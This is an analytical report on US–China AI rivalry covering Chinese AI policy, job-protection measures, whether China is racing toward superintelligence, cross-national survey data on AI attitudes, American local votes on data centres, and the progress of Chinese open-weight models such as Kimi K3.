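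Much of the plan aims to get more computing out of the chips China already has. According to Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, a national network would send computing jobs to underused data centres, central planners would have more say over where new ones are built, and companies would move from their own servers to large cloud providers. Only about 28% of Chinese computing use is in the cloud, by one official think tank's measure, compared with about 60% in the United States. Schaefer attributes the focus on efficiency to American export controls. The controls make waste a bigger problem, but planners had reason to act anyway because many data centres were largely idle.

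The state also steers developers with money. Charles Sun of Yale points to a proposed 20% advantage for Chinese products when government buyers compare bids, and to subsidies that reportedly halve electricity costs for some data centres with Chinese chips. Zhipu adapted its models to Huawei and Cambricon chips before the plan was final, because public-sector customers increasingly expected it. The link between rivalry and Zhipu's decision is fairly clear, since the company was seeking contracts in a market shaped by US chip restrictions and Chinese incentives to use domestic chips.

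AGI, or AI with the full range of human abilities, gets only one cautious phrase, about exploring paths towards it. The government's work report for 2026 doesn't mention it. The writer Johanna Costigan argues in the DigiChina forum that the Chinese term, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, is better translated as "general-purpose AI", which sounds less like a rival to human intelligence. But the state news agency Xinhua translated it as "artificial general intelligence" in *China to advance smart economy, promote digital, intelligent development* (2026). The choice of verb is more revealing than the translation, since planners want to "accelerate" other AI projects but only to "explore" AGI.

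### Does policy follow the leaders' confidence?

Singer and Sheehan argue that China's leaders tighten control of AI when they feel strong and loosen it when the country's technology or economy is weak. To support this theory, they divide the years since 2017 into four eras.

| Era | Leaders' view of Chinese AI | Economy | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Go-Go", 2017 to early 2020 | Behind, but catching up | Growth of about 6.5% a year | Heavy investment, few rules |
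| "Crackdown", 2020 to late 2022 | Largely caught up | Growth of 2.3% in 2020, 8.4% in 2021 | Fines, investigations, rules on algorithms |
| "Catch-Up", late 2022 to early 2025 | Behind again after ChatGPT | Growth of 3.1% in 2022, property crisis | Softer rules, more influence for the NDRC |
| "Crossroads", from early 2025 | Near the frontier after R1 | Still weak | Mixed |

Confidence fits policy in the first three eras better than economic growth does. Policy was loose in the first era even though the economy was growing steadily, and the crackdown began in 2020, when growth was unusually low. In 2025, confidence after DeepSeek's R1 should have led to tighter control, while the weak economy should have led to looser control.

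Several Chinese measures in 2025 look like tighter regulation of AI. One is a set of rules on labelling AI-generated content, which regulators adopted in March and which took effect in September. Providers have to add a visible notice, such as "AI-generated", and a hidden, machine-readable tag in the file's data. Sheehan writes in *China is getting worried about AI & jobs* that a labelling requirement first appeared in a 2021 regulation on recommendation algorithms, and that officials made it more precise in successive documents. So although the 2025 rules followed DeepSeek's success, officials would probably have reached this stage that year even if DeepSeek had failed.

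Model registration also began during the crackdown. A March 2022 regulation required companies to register the algorithms that choose what users see, and the internet regulator later extended the system to chatbots and other generative AI. Its staff check how reliably a model gives acceptable answers to politically sensitive questions. Companies registered 64 generative services in 2023 and 238 in 2024. Singer and Sheehan take the increase as a sign that regulators trust their ability to control what models write. But there were also many more products to register, and the increase came before R1, when the leaders supposedly still felt behind.

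They also suggest that chatbots may worry censors less than social media does because a forbidden answer about Taiwan reaches one user, while a post can reach millions.

The treatment of DeepSeek is the best evidence for the theory. Within months of R1's release, officials in its home province of Zhejiang were reportedly screening potential investors and telling recruiters not to approach its staff. Some employees reportedly had to hand in their passports, and the authorities told leading AI researchers to avoid travel to the United States. These restrictions were a direct result of DeepSeek's new importance, but they were meant to keep valuable knowledge in the country, and they did not stop DeepSeek from building or publishing its models. The earlier crackdown on Alibaba and Didi was far more damaging.

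Meanwhile, Xi Jinping reassured entrepreneurs, and the State Council promised an "inclusive and prudent" approach to AI that would tolerate failed trials. On the whole, officials in 2025 tightened control over information and people while encouraging companies to sell and use AI. A theory in which leaders either tighten or loosen control across the board can't describe this well.

Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, offers a different explanation of the same history. The Five-Year Plan endorses "trigger-based regulation", in which officials let a new technology spread and step in once it causes visible trouble. On this account, officials issued the 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms when they did because hundreds of millions of people were by then getting their news from such algorithms. If so, leaders' confidence may affect the harshness of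 a rule more than its timing.

### Protecting jobs from AI

Official concern about jobs also began with a public controversy. In mid-2024 a taxi company in Wuhan publicly accused technology companies of "snatching the rice bowls" of drivers, as Baidu was expanding its driverless taxis there. After one of the cars hit a pedestrian, the complaint became a leading topic on Chinese social media. Several people in China's AI policy community independently told Sheehan that the episode made officials take the threat to jobs seriously.

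In early 2024 and again in early 2026, Sheehan asked about a dozen such people to rank seven AI risks. The risk to jobs rose from sixth to second, almost level with misinformation. He calls the exercise very unscientific, but official documents have also given jobs more attention. In AI Plus, the State Council called for assessments of AI's risks to employment. A few months later, a standards body issued voluntary guidance for companies on conducting them. In January 2026 the labour ministry promised policies on AI and employment, and the Five-Year Plan includes a short passage on the subject.

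A Beijing arbitrator went further, ruling that a company had acted illegally when it dismissed a worker because AI could do the job. The company argued that the arrival of AI was a major change in the circumstances behind the employment contract. The arbitrator held that such a change must be unforeseeable and beyond the parties' control, whereas the company had chosen to adopt AI. The city's labour bureau publicised the case, and Xinhua defended the decision, which suggests some support higher in government. Sheehan doubts that the approach could survive strong competitive pressure and thinks officials mainly want to slow the change down.

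High youth unemployment gave officials a reason to restrict what companies can do with AI, which fits poorly with the Carnegie theory that a weak economy leads them to relax their rules. The conflict between the pressure to relax rules and the pressure to protect jobs will grow if AI Plus succeeds, because faster adoption would threaten more jobs at once.

### The dispute over China's aims

The American argument for racing often assumes that China wants to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, before the United States does. In a book chapter called *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, University of Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh disputes the claim that China is racing to superintelligence in order to dominate the world with it, though he doesn't deny that the countries compete. Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion that the story "is almost entirely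 constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) describes the reasoning behind such a race, which it calls the "dominance doctrine". On this view, once AI can do most AI research, a small lead would grow because the better system would also improve faster. The leader would then use its AI to develop weapons that overcome every rival's defences, including nuclear ones. Most of the statements the paper cites in support come from people in the United States, such as the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner.

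Chinese public policy considerably supports Ó hÉigeartaigh's view. AI Plus is about using AI, and the Five-Year Plan barely mentions AGI. Chan told Congress that the goal of Chinese policymakers "is not to achieve AGI". Officials have also blocked most purchases of Nvidia's H200 chips while Chinese developers were short of compute. A government that expected superintelligence to decide the balance of power within a few years would be unlikely to refuse the best chips it could get. But it might refuse them if it expected a longer contest and wanted to build its own chip industry first. The refusal is therefore better evidence about how soon Chinese leaders expect superintelligence to matter than about their ambitions.

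Some Chinese companies do aim to create AGI. Liang Wenfeng has said publicly that this is DeepSeek's goal, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, made it his company's primary objective, according to a Bloomberg report that Amadori and colleagues cite. The state supports these companies with public money and access to officials, and planners want to explore building extremely large computing clusters, which developers could use to train more capable models. Chan compares China's effort to make its own chips to the Manhattan Project. But factories and hospitals need chips too, so none of this shows which goal the state is pursuing.

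China's emphasis on adoption could also reflect a lack of compute. Chan says the United States would have the decisive advantage if the race came down to compute. That gives China's leaders good reason to stress efficiency, robots and factories, whatever they would do with ten times as many chips. Rendall and colleagues say only that China is not obviously racing "in public". Nobody outside the leadership knows what its members say in private, and they may disagree.

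The rivalry has some basis in Chinese policy. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces American fears to China's 2017 plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. That ambition was broader than superintelligence, an idea Americans later attached to it. By 2024 a congressional commission on China was recommending a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to acquire AGI.

In September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called on AI companies to slow the rate at which they make models more capable, and Elon Musk and Sam Altman agreed. Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun replied that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt international cooperation (Xinhua, *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance*, 2026). China's minister of state security had just published an essay on six risks of AI, including a threat to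 the political regime (Rao, *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*, 2026). Officials therefore take some dangers seriously but still don't want to slow down. This position is consistent with racing to superintelligence, but also with mainly wanting economic growth.

Ó hÉigeartaigh's claim therefore convincingly describes what the Chinese government says and does in public, but it goes too far if used to deny that any important Chinese developer is trying to build AGI.

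### Why the answer matters: a two-player game

A simple game shows why this dispute matters. Two countries each choose whether to develop AI carefully or fast, without knowing the other's choice. The numbers are one country's payoffs, and higher is better.

| Own choice | Rival is careful | Rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 3 | 1 |
| Fast | 4 in the first version, 2.5 in the second | 2 |

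Let *p* be the probability that the rival is careful. The average payoffs are:

- Careful: 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 2*p*
- Fast, first version: 4*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + 2*p*
- Fast, second version: 2.5*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + 0.5*p*

In the first version, going fast is better by exactly 1, whatever the rival does. Both countries therefore go fast and get 2 each, although they could have had 3 each. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Reassurance doesn't help, because even a country that is certain its rival will be cautious does better by going fast. The countries could escape only by changing the payoffs, for example with a treaty that imposes a penalty greater than 1 for going fast.

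In the second version, caution is at least as good as speed when 1 + 2*p* ≥ 2 + 0.5*p*, or *p* ≥ 2/3, where *p* is the probability that the rival is careful. If a country thinks that probability is 80%, its expected payoff is 2.6 from caution and 2.4 from speed. At 50%, it is 2 from caution and 2.25 from speed. This version is a stag hunt, named after a story in which hunters can catch a stag only if all of them keep to the plan.

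Beliefs about China matter most in the second version. Suppose both countries would prefer to be careful together, but Americans wrongly put the chance of Chinese caution at 50%. The United States then goes fast, Chinese leaders see this and go fast too, and the American belief comes true. Rendall and colleagues fear that China may feel compelled to race in this way if the story of a race takes hold. In the first version, the dispute would make no difference, because the United States would go fast even if it were sure that China was careful.

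Which version is closer to reality depends on a country's payoff from going fast alone. Someone who accepts the dominance doctrine would put that payoff at 4 or higher. Someone who expects rivals to catch up within months, or who fears losing control of the technology, would put it lower. Suppose that going fast alone is worth 4 if all goes well and 0 if control fails, which happens with probability *q*. The average payoff is then 4(1 − *q*), which falls to 3 at *q* = 25% and to 2.5 at *q* = 37.5%. Above 25%, a country would rather be careful if it trusted its rival to be careful too. Strictly, the other payoffs should change as well, because a disaster in one country could harm both.

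The two countries may also have different payoffs. If China alone would get 4 by going fast, it will always go fast, and an American government that knows this does best to go fast as well. Because one country determined to race is enough to cause a race, dismissing China's ambitions would be a serious mistake if they were real.

The numbers are invented, and the model leaves out a lot. Real governments choose many times, can watch each other's data centres and can slow down by degrees. They can also go fast in one area and carefully in another, as China might by spreading existing AI quickly without trying hard to build superintelligence. Knowledge also spreads between countries. If copying a rival's published models raised the lone careful player's payoff from 1 to more than 2, being careful would be the better choice in the second version whatever the rival did.

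The largest omission is that private companies develop nearly all the leading models. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic compete with one another at least as hard as with anyone in China, and DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot also compete at home. A company that moves quickly can win customers while the public bears much of the risk. Developers may therefore face the first version of the game even when their governments face the second. Two careful governments would each have to restrain their own companies and convince the other that they had done so. Amodei, Musk and Altman may sincerely prefer to slow down together, but a company can say this without giving anything up, and it can lose customers if it delays a model.

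## What surveys say about optimism in the two countries

China's AI Plus plan depends on companies, officials and households taking up AI, and in surveys Chinese people seem far more willing to do so than Americans. Some commentators count this as an advantage, and Semafor's *China’s trust of AI is higher than the US’* (2025) suggested that it could give Beijing an edge. That would be true only if the surveys measured the same feeling in both countries and the feeling influenced what companies and governments do.

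### The main surveys

Edelman's *Trust and Artificial Intelligence at a Crossroads* (2025) reports the widest gap, with 87% of Chinese respondents trusting AI compared with 32% of Americans. Edelman, a public relations firm, surveyed 1,000 people online in each of five countries, including the United States and mainland China, between 17 and 27 October 2025. Respondents rated their trust in AI on a nine-point scale, and the firm counted the top four points as trust.

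The firm also asked how people felt about the growing use of AI, with five possible answers: resistant, hesitant, comfortable, enthusiastic and passionate. It counted the first two as rejecting AI and the last two as embracing it. In China 54% embraced it and 10% rejected it, while in the United States 17% embraced it and 49% rejected it. "Rejecting" includes people who said they were hesitant, so the label makes Americans sound more hostile than their answers were.

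The University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025) reports an online survey of 48,340 people in 47 countries, conducted between November 2024 and January 2025. In China, 68% of respondents were willing to trust AI, 92% accepted or approved of it, and only 10% thought its risks outweighed its benefits. But 67% were concerned about negative outcomes, and 51% had experienced or seen some.

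The polling company Ipsos (2026) asks people every year whether they agree with statements such as "Products and services using artificial intelligence make me excited". Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026), a chapter of the AI Index, uses the 2025 round, which covered 23,216 adults in 30 countries between 21 March and 4 April. Ipsos gave Stanford the Chinese results directly and may not include them in its own reports, so outsiders will find them harder to check. The 2026 round covered 23,532 adults in 32 countries between 20 March and 3 April, according to Malay Mail (2026).

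Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* covers 25 countries in the first half of 2025, but not China. Its only figures about China measure how much people in other countries trust China to regulate AI.

| Pollster | Date | Answer | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edelman | October 2025 | Trusts AI | 87% | 32% |
| Edelman | October 2025 | Embraces its growing use | 54% | 17% |
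| Edelman | October 2025 | Expects "people like me" to be left behind | 26% | 54% |
| University of Melbourne and KPMG | Winter 2024–25 | Willing to trust AI at work | 73% | About half |
| Ipsos | Spring 2025 | AI products have more benefits than drawbacks | Over 85% | Under 45% |
| Ipsos | Spring 2025 | AI products make me excited | 84% | 38% |
| Ipsos | Spring 2026 | AI products make me excited | 83% | 33% |
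| Pew Research Center | June 2025 | More concerned than excited | Not surveyed | About half |

Public attitudes to AI in China do not seem to depend much on how well Chinese developers are doing. Edelman found that Chinese trust in AI rose by nine points between November 2023 and October 2025. National pride in DeepSeek's R1, released between those dates, could explain the increase, but trust also rose by ten points in Britain and 14 in Brazil, neither of which had an equivalent of DeepSeek. And 78% of Chinese respondents already trusted AI in November 2023, when China's leaders believed the country had fallen behind.

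### What could inflate the Chinese figures

The online samples probably contain too many educated city dwellers. More than 90% of the Chinese employees in the Melbourne survey said they intentionally used AI at work. But according to The Ideas Letter, China had just over 600 million users of generative AI in 2026, up 142% in a year, which implies about 250 million a year earlier. Employment figures in ChinaTechNews' *China's workers losing jobs due to rapid AI rollout* (2026), a summary of a Guardian report, imply that China has roughly 730 million workers. Even though "AI" covers more than chatbots and "employees" leaves out farmers and the self-employed, these numbers are too far apart for the sample to represent Chinese workers as a whole.

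Stanford HAI acknowledges this weakness of online surveys in emerging economies. It adds that the differences between countries remained after the Melbourne researchers controlled for age and education.

A rough calculation suggests that sampling can't explain the whole gap between the two countries. About 450 million Chinese people, or 32% of the population, live in rural areas. Suppose that the 2026 Ipsos survey reached only city dwellers, 83% of whom were excited about AI, and that 33% of rural people were excited, the same share as in the US. The national figure would then be 0.68 × 83 + 0.32 × 33, or about 67%, which is still twice the American figure.

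The wording of the questions matters at least as much. Pew Research Center interviewed nationally representative samples face to face in India and Indonesia, and asked people whether they were more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. No more than 30% of people in any country surveyed said they were mainly excited. A year later, Ipsos found that 79% of Indians and 76% of Indonesians were excited, but its respondents could agree that AI made them excited and also agree that it made them nervous, as 63% of Indians did. Reported excitement in China would probably be much lower under Pew's method too. It would also be lower in the US, so the question wording casts more doubt on how high the Chinese figure is than on the gap between the two countries.

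Two pollsters can get quite different answers to similar questions, even in one country. In late March 2025, 44% of Americans told Pew Research Center that they trusted their country to regulate AI effectively. Stanford HAI reports that in another survey from the same weeks, 31% trusted their government to regulate it responsibly.

Chinese respondents may also give high ratings to almost anything. Edelman asked whom people trusted to tell the truth about generative AI. Between 80% and 88% of Chinese respondents trusted each of 11 kinds of people, including company bosses (83%) and online influencers (84%), which is similar to the 87% who trusted AI itself. Among Americans, trust in the same 11 groups ranged from 27% to 71%.

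When asked to choose between two opposite statements, 71% of respondents in China and 40% in the United States thought generative AI would improve most people's working lives. Respondents can't simply agree with everything in this format, and the gap is 31 points, compared with 55 on the trust question. Part of the difference between the countries may come from how people tend to answer surveys, but a large difference remains.

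Some Chinese respondents may be cautious because the government promotes AI and a complaint could sound like criticism of the state. Edelman asked people in the other four countries whether they trusted government leaders or regulators to tell the truth about AI, but it did not ask Chinese respondents and doesn't give a reason.

Pollsters can estimate this kind of caution with a list experiment. Half the respondents see four harmless statements and say only how many they agree with. The other half see the same four plus a sensitive one, such as "AI will harm people like me". If the averages are 2.1 and 2.5, about 40% agree with the sensitive statement, and none of them has had to say so. If only 26% agreed when asked directly, caution would account for the other 14 points. Without such a test, nobody can say how much caution raises the Chinese results.

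### The "last bus"

In an essay for Asterisk magazine, Zilan Qian argues that much of China's apparent optimism is a fear of being left behind. Qian traces this fear to the late 1990s, when the government closed or restructured state companies under the slogan "reduce headcount, increase efficiency". More than 24 million people had lost state-sector jobs by the end of 1999. In Tiexi, a district of Shenyang, half of the 300,000 industrial workers lost their jobs. These workers lost much more than their wages, because state employers had also provided housing, medical care, schooling and a pension.

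Over the same decade, the economy of southern China's Pearl River Delta grew almost eightfold. As some people got rich and others lost everything, many Chinese people concluded that nobody could stop the change and that those who failed had not tried hard enough. The anthropologist Xiang Biao calls the resulting attitude a "last bus" mentality, in which each opportunity looks like the final one.

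Many people in China saw English lessons as their last chance to get ahead around 2000, and saw programming the same way in the late 2010s. In 2023 more than 250,000 people paid for basic AI courses. In 2026 thousands queued outside technology companies' offices to have engineers install an AI agent called OpenClaw, despite official warnings about its security. Qian sees these rushes as a reason to doubt that public enthusiasm gives China a strategic advantage, because the government benefits from them but can't direct them.

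If Qian is right, people can honestly tell a pollster that AI is beneficial and still feel they have no choice but to use it. Common survey questions don't distinguish between the two, so someone might say they "accept" AI because they like it or because they think it is coming anyway.

The high level of trust in AI among Chinese respondents is not a simple measure of hope. Among those who trusted AI, 85% told Edelman that generative AI "is being forced upon me whether I want it or not", compared with 48% of Americans who trusted AI. If the Chinese answers are sincere, about three-quarters of all Chinese respondents both trust AI and feel that generative AI is being forced on them. If the answers instead reflect a habit of agreeing with survey statements, that habit probably also raises other Chinese results, including those for excitement.

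Another answer seems to count against Qian. Only 26% of Chinese respondents, compared with 54% of Americans, expected people like them to be left behind by generative AI. Even among the poorest quarter of Chinese respondents, the share was 36%, lower than the 47% among the richest quarter of Americans. But when the University of Melbourne and KPMG asked employees whether they worried about being left behind if they did *not* use AI at work, at least 49% in China said they did. These results are compatible if many Chinese people think AI will reward them as long as they keep up.

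Qian's historical explanation of the mood is weaker than Qian's description of it. Chinese people aged 18 to 34, who are too young to remember much of the layoffs, trust AI as much as those over 55 do. Qian thinks the attitude has spread to people who never lost a job, which is possible but hard to test. Thailand, Indonesia and South Korea also report high excitement, at 77%, 76% and 74%, without the same layoffs. Something these countries share with China, such as fast growth within living memory, may explain more of the enthusiasm than any event in Chinese history.

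### Pragmatic optimism

Selina Xu, who researches China and AI policy for the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, describes China in The Ideas Letter as "a nation of reluctant but pragmatic techno-optimists". She bases her account on living memory. Successful middle-aged entrepreneurs told her they ate meat once a year as children. People who have seen technology and incomes advance together tend to see AI as the next useful machine after the smartphone. According to Xu, Americans worry more about losing control over their lives, a fear that runs through Western fiction from *Frankenstein* to *The Terminator*, while Chinese people worry more about becoming poor again.

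Xu found that people in China worried less about jobs than Americans did, even though the Chinese job market was worse. Many blamed their troubles on falling property prices and intense competition rather than AI. These observations come from travel and conversations, many with people who work in technology, so they may not describe the whole country.

Xu and Qian both see hope and fear in the Chinese mood, but their accounts lead to different predictions if AI destroys many jobs. If people are pragmatists, they should become less enthusiastic, and Xu doubts that the positive mood would survive large layoffs in the technology industry. If they are afraid of being left behind, as in Qian's account, they should rush to learn AI even faster, so use would rise while the mood got worse. Ipsos found in 2026 that 79% of Chinese respondents used AI tools despite not always trusting them, the highest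 share among the Asia-Pacific countries it surveyed. That fits Qian's account slightly better, though many people use things they don't fully trust simply because they are useful.

A pair of questions could separate hope from fear more directly:

- Would you give up AI for a year if everyone around you kept using it?
- Would you give it up for a year if everyone else gave it up too?

People who value what AI does for them should answer no to both. People who use it only to keep up should answer no to the first and yes to the second, because they can't fall behind if nobody is using it. If 80% refused the first offer and 50% refused the second, at least 30% would be using AI mainly out of fear of falling behind. Pollsters should ask these questions in the United States too, where many people who dislike AI may use it for the same reason.

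### Which country Americans think is ahead

Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports that three times as many Americans thought China was more advanced in developing AI as thought the United States was. Pew surveyed 3,488 adults between 22 and 28 June 2026. It drew them from a panel recruited by randomly sampling home addresses, which is a better method than inviting volunteers online.

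| Group | China ahead | US ahead | About equal | Not sure | US leadership extremely or very important |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 36% | 12% | 18% | 33% | 43% |
| Men | 31% | 18% | 22% | 29% | 50% |
| Women | 41% | 7% | 14% | 37% | 36% |
| Republicans and leaners | 30% | 17% | 20% | 33% | 54% |
| Democrats and leaners | 43% | 9% | 16% | 32% | 34% |

In tests, however, the best American model led the best Chinese one by 2.7%, according to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026). Only 12% of Americans said the United States was ahead, although the 18% who called the countries about equal were not far wrong. Chatbot users were more likely than non-users to put the United States ahead, by 16% to 9%, but 36% of each group put China ahead.

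The question was about developing AI in general, so some people may have been thinking of robots, factories or power stations, where China is strong. Others may have remembered the alarm over DeepSeek. American companies and officials have spent years warning that China was catching up, and some people may have concluded that it already had.

In the table, women and Democrats are more likely than men and Republicans to think China is ahead, but less likely to think it very important that the United States leads. This is the opposite of what we would expect if fear of falling behind made people want to race. These are averages for large groups, so individuals may differ, but they suggest that party loyalty shapes support for the race more than beliefs about who is winning. Age matters too. Among people aged 65 and over, 56% call US leadership extremely or very important, compared with 26%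 of those under 30.

None of the surveys asked Chinese people which country was ahead, so they do not measure the confidence that people expressed in early 2025 when they spoke of *guoyun*, or national destiny. The closest result is from 2026, when 77% of Chinese respondents told Ipsos that more use of AI would improve the economy, but this does not show whether they thought China was ahead.

### American votes on data centres

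By 2026, AI had become unpopular enough to matter in American elections. The Ideas Letter reports that only Iran and the Democratic Party had worse net ratings than AI in a March 2026 NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters. According to Stanford HAI, 41% of Americans feared that federal regulation of AI would not go far enough, while 27% feared it would go too far. The Trump administration had spent much of the previous year trying to override state AI laws, but Congress had refused to help.

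On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres and favoured limits in 40. They approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centres, including five complete bans, 12 partial bans and three six-month moratoriums (Bonatesta 2026, *Voters favored limiting data center development*). They also defeated 13 measures that would have helped developers or expressed support for them. In the remaining case, voters in Harwood, North Dakota, rejected an extra review of large projects.

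These results can't be read as a national opinion poll, because people usually demand a vote where a project has already angered them. Of the 40 measures in Bonatesta's list, 21 were in Ohio and nine were non-binding.

*Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) lists voters' concerns as electricity costs, land use and local control. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) adds pollution and describes a fight that Black environmental organisers had begun years earlier. Most voters did not seem to be judging AI itself, and a person can oppose a data centre next door while wanting the United States to lead in AI.

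The votes affect policy because local governments control zoning. The White House wants faster construction, but its December 2025 order proposed leaving states to decide where data centres go. In Grove City, Ohio, voters must now approve any project that uses more than 20 megawatts of electricity, 50 acres of land or 500,000 gallons of water a day. OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas, has a planned capacity of 1,200 megawatts, 60 times Grove City's electricity threshold.

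A developer that loses a vote can look for another town, so the main effects are likely to be delay and higher costs. Resistance in Ohio is still awkward for the industry because OpenAI has leased one of its largest planned campuses there. Three more local votes are due in December, two in Clarksville, Arkansas, and one in Mandan, North Dakota.

### Robotaxis and job fears in China

Chinese residents can't force a vote on a technology they dislike, but some have protested. The best-known case is the 2024 dispute over Baidu's driverless taxis in Wuhan. Bangkok Post's *Baidu robotaxis draw complaints from human drivers* describes a fleet of more than 500 cars in a city of 13.7 million people. A local taxi company asked the transport authority to limit the driverless taxis, saying that four of its own 159 taxis had stopped operating since April because of falling income.

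Baidu's fleet was small compared with the city's estimated 24,000 taxi drivers (Fortune, 2024), but Baidu was charging very low fares to win customers. Residents also complained that the cars were slow and hesitant, and nicknamed them "silly radishes". As the argument spread online, Wuhan's transport bureau responded to what it called rumours, Sixth Tone reported, and the rollout continued.

In March 2026 a technical failure stopped dozens of Baidu's cars in Wuhan, stranding passengers and blocking traffic. Regulators then suspended new robotaxi licences nationwide, according to S&P Global's *Mainland China halts new Level 4 robo-taxi licenses*. ChinaTechNews reports that Baidu's fleet left the roads during an investigation and some taxi drivers got their work back. China began approving robotaxis again in July, according to San Vicente (2026) in *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation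 des robotaxis*.

Censorship could make the Chinese public look more content than it is, but there is little direct evidence that officials suppressed the drivers' complaints. The trade publication All About Industries says foreign critics have accused China of removing some reports of self-driving accidents from the internet, apparently to protect the industry, but that accusation doesn't concern protests about jobs. Officials may have deleted some posts about the drivers' dispute, but they didn't prevent a national argument, since the taxi company's letter spread widely and Chinese media covered the dispute.

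Worries about work have since spread well beyond taxi drivers. Associated Press' *Workers in China worry over being replaced* (2026) found fears of replacement as AI began to change the job market. In June 2026 the official trade union newspaper, Workers' Daily, urged regulators to protect workers and warned that AI could displace 70 million jobs (Stanciuc, 2026, *China's Workers' Daily calls for AI labour protections*). An official newspaper probably would not print such a warning if the subject were forbidden.

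The clearest sign of an effect on policy came on 23 October 2026, when new guidelines from the State Council, China's cabinet, told local officials to be careful about how widely and how fast they introduce AI in industries that employ many workers. In *China's AI Jobs Problem*, Farquharson (2026) considers this the first time a body with such authority has called so unequivocally for slower adoption. The State Council had set the AI Plus targets 14 months earlier.

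Besides public anxiety, Chinese officials may have an economic reason to slow down. Many Chinese economists fear that companies will replace workers with AI, those workers will spend less, and weaker sales will push companies to cut still more jobs. Officials who accepted this argument would want to slow down even if nobody had complained. The two motives are hard to separate, because mass unemployment would threaten both the economy and social order.

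Chinese people report far less fear of AI than Americans do, yet China's government has gone further than the US government in telling employers and local officials to protect jobs from it. Chinese officials seem to be responding more to the risk of unrest among the people who stand to lose than to average opinion. They still support AI, and in the same guidelines the State Council told schools and universities to expand AI courses "at an exceptional pace" so that workers could retrain. Some of those who have already retrained complain on social media that their work labelling data is dull and badly paid, and that employers don't value their certificates.

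## Kimi K3, open-weight models and the size of the gap in 2026

Overall tests of AI models put the United States ahead of China, although many Americans think China is ahead. The size of the US lead varies between tests. The debate intensified on 16 July 2026, when the Beijing start-up Moonshot announced Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, and promised to publish its weights. One popular index placed K3 about six weeks behind the best American models, while another placed it about five months behind.

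### Why Chinese developers publish their weights

The simplest reason for a developer to publish a model's weights is to reach more users. According to China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash processed about 85 trillion tokens in the 30 days to early October 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that lets programmers switch between models. That was more than any other model, and Zhipu's GLM 5.3 Flash came third. Outsiders also improve the models they download. Jin and colleagues found that the best modified versions of open models repeatedly matched or beat the official releases of the same size, so a developer that publishes its weights gets some free research.

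Foreign customers may not want to send their data to Beijing, and with an open model they don't have to. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, lists benefits of such models that include private hosting and the assurance that the developer can't later change or withdraw them. Closed American models looked less dependable in that respect after June 2026, when an export order took Anthropic's two best models off the market for 19 days. Trust in Chinese models is still limited, though. Jin and colleagues found that researchers at American companies often refer to Chinese models in their papers, but that American patents hardly mention them. They suspect that company lawyers prefer not to disclose the connection.

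Publishing a model's weights also helps a developer that is short of chips, because other people can supply the chips that run the model for users. The US government's testing centre, CAISI, ran DeepSeek's V4 Pro on rented H200 and B200 chips, although Nvidia is not allowed to sell the B200 to China at all. Openness is therefore convenient under export controls, though Chinese policy favoured it before the controls existed.

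Pride matters as well. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told 36Kr in 2024 that open source was more a cultural act than a commercial one, and that it earned a company respect and attracted talented people. In July 2026, Xi Jinping himself called for open-source development at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, where Moonshot was showing K3 that week.

The main drawback of publishing a model's weights is lost income, because any cloud company can run the model and charge less than its developer does. Competitors can also study it. Chinese developers therefore place some limits on access and use. Alibaba publishes many of its Qwen models but sells access to the largest, such as Qwen3-Max. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K2 requires very large commercial users to display the model's name. It also sold access to K3.1 Pro, the successor to K3, for about a month before publishing the weights.

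K3's size gives Moonshot some protection. Even at 4 bits per parameter, storing the model takes 1,400 gigabytes, the memory of ten H200 chips, and running it takes more. Most people who use K3 will have to pay somebody to run it, and Moonshot can compete for their business.

### From Qwen and Kimi K2 to K3

At the start of 2025, Moonshot kept most of its models closed. After DeepSeek released R1, Moonshot and Zhipu moved towards publishing their models. Kimi K2, which Moonshot released in July 2025, had a trillion parameters and used 32 billion of them for each token, a more extreme version of the mixture-of-experts design in DeepSeek's V3. The scores below come from the data that Epoch AI used on 1 September 2026. The last column compares each model with the highest-scoring American model already released.

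| Open-weight model | Developer | Release | Score | Points behind the best American model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | DeepSeek | January 2025 | 139.7 | 3.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | Alibaba | April 2025 | 139.6 | 7.4 |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot | July 2025 | 140.6 | 6.9 |
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | August 2025 | 140.7 | 6.8 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot | November 2025 | 146.1 | 4.2 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Moonshot | April 2026 | 151.0 | 7.6 |
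| V4 Pro | DeepSeek | April 2026 | 149.2 | 12.5 |
| GLM-5.2 | Zhipu | June 2026 | 152.0 | 10.5 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | July 2026 | 157.3 | 5.2 |

K3 scored 5.3 points more than GLM-5.2, which was only a month older. The best American models took about four and a half months to improve that much.

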